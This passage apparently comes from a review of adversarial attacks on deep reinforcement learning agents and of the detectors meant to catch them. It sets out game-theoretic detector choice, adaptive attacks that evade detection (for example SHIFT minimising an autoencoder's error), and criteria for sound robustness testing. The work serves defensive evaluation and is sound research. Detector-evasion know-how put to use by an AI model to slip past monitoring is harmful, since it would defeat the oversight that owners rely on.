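The result of a test also depends on whether the attacker or the defender can respond to the other's last move. Suppose an owner has two detectors but can run only one at a time, because both together would raise too many false alarms. Detector A catches every brief, well-timed attack but no steady, gentle ones, and Detector B does the reverse. If undetected, a brief attack lowers the agent's score by 10 points and a steady one lowers it by 6.

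If the owner always runs detector A and the attacker knows this, the attacker uses the steady attack and the agent loses 6 points. Most white-box tests measure this situation, in which the attacker chooses an attack after the detector is fixed.

If the owner sees the steady attack and switches to B, the loss falls to zero until the attacker responds with a timed attack, which raises it to 10. A test that retrains the detector on known attacks and then stops therefore measures a temporary advantage. The same happens when the owner retrains the agent. Tekgul and colleagues note that attackers can easily compute a new universal perturbation against a network retrained to resist the old one.

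*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attacks by other agents in a shared environment. In a StarCraft battle, it applies a defence called PATROL, then retrains the attacking agents and attacks again. According to the paper, PATROL can work well with one attacker and one victim, but it assumes that the defender knows the attacker's agent beforehand. The paper does not apply the same test to detectors, which it describes as useful only against attacks that manipulate the environment.

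The owner can also choose a detector at random before each episode and keep the choice secret. If detector A runs 62.5 percent of the time, the agent loses 3.75 points on average under either attack, so the attacker gains nothing by knowing the odds. If the attacker also uses the timed attack 37.5 percent of the time, the two sides are in equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing its own odds. The secret choice works like a key, since the owner can freely draw a new one for each episode. Choosing at random would not help against an attack that both detectors miss.

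The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game in which one side's loss is the other's gain has such an equilibrium. Finding it for a deep reinforcement learning agent is much harder. Franzmeyer and colleagues describe the contest between attacker and agent as such a game. The agent can base each decision on everything it has seen so far, so the game has infinitely many states, and they call it difficult to solve. They avoid the problem by having the attacker prepare for the best possible detector. False alarms complicate the game further, because they harm the owner without necessarily benefiting the attacker.

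Approximate equilibria have not made agents safe so far. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* tests its attack on a DQN agent trained, as a defence, towards the equilibrium of a turn-based game with an attacker. The attack cut the agent's average Pong score from 18.0 to −9.7. An agent with ordinary training against attacks did about as badly, falling from 17.9 to −10.2. Neither agent had a detector, and no one appears to have computed an equilibrium for a deep reinforcement learning agent and a detector together.

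### What a sound adaptive test needs

An adaptive test should attack everything between the sensor and the agent's action, including any denoiser or fallback that takes over after an alarm. It should run for whole episodes, because an attack that works on recorded observations may fail once the agent's actions change later observations.

Before concluding from a failed attack that the detector is robust, the tester should check the attack's loss. With the damage term removed, the search should be able to avoid detection on almost every observation. If the search raises the detector's score instead, the loss has a sign error, as it may have had in the test of the detector with a denoiser. With no budget limit, an attack on a detector that judges observations one at a time should nearly always succeed, because the attacker can show the agent a clean observation from a different situation. If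 the adaptive attack does less damage than the non-adaptive one, the tester should report the non-adaptive result and keep improving the adaptive attack.

If the detector uses random draws, the attacker should average over them and measure success on fresh draws.

Testers should use both per-step searches and learned attackers because they fail for different reasons. A per-step search can find a precise perturbation but doesn't plan ahead, while a learned attacker can plan but may stop improving long before it finds the strongest attack.

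The results should show the agent's return against the share of attacked episodes that raise an alarm, for attackers of varying caution, as Kazari and colleagues did for teams of agents. All points should use the same false positive rate per episode. To show with 95 percent confidence that this rate is at most 1 percent, the owner needs about 300 clean episodes with no alarms. These episodes must be separate from the ones used to set the threshold. The return should include any losses before the alarm.

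Finally, people who did not design the detector should attack it with access to its code and weights. No detector in the table has been tested this way.

Recent attack papers have done little to fill this gap. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, tested their attack on simulated cars, some of them trained to resist perturbations, but used no detector. Their attack seeks the perturbation that maximises

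−ln ∫ √(π(a|s + η) π(a|s)) da

This quantity, the Bhattacharyya distance, is zero if the agent's action probabilities stay the same and grows as the original and new probabilities overlap less. In a task where the car has to reach a goal, the attack lowered the average reward from 26.0 to 20.0. But visual foresight also measures how much the action probabilities change, so a stronger attack of this kind could be easier to detect.

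Other attack papers from 2025 and 2026 include detectors, but usually run them only on finished attacks. Chen and colleagues did this with the team-mate predictors, as did Niu and colleagues. SHIFT, the attack by Sun, Liu and colleagues, instead lowers an autoencoder's error while generating each frame.

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* uses two detectors from image classification. They flagged 35 to 47 percent of the attack's perturbed observations, compared with 77 to 87 percent for FGSM. The paper doesn't give a false positive rate, so it is unclear whether an agent's owner could act on those alarms.
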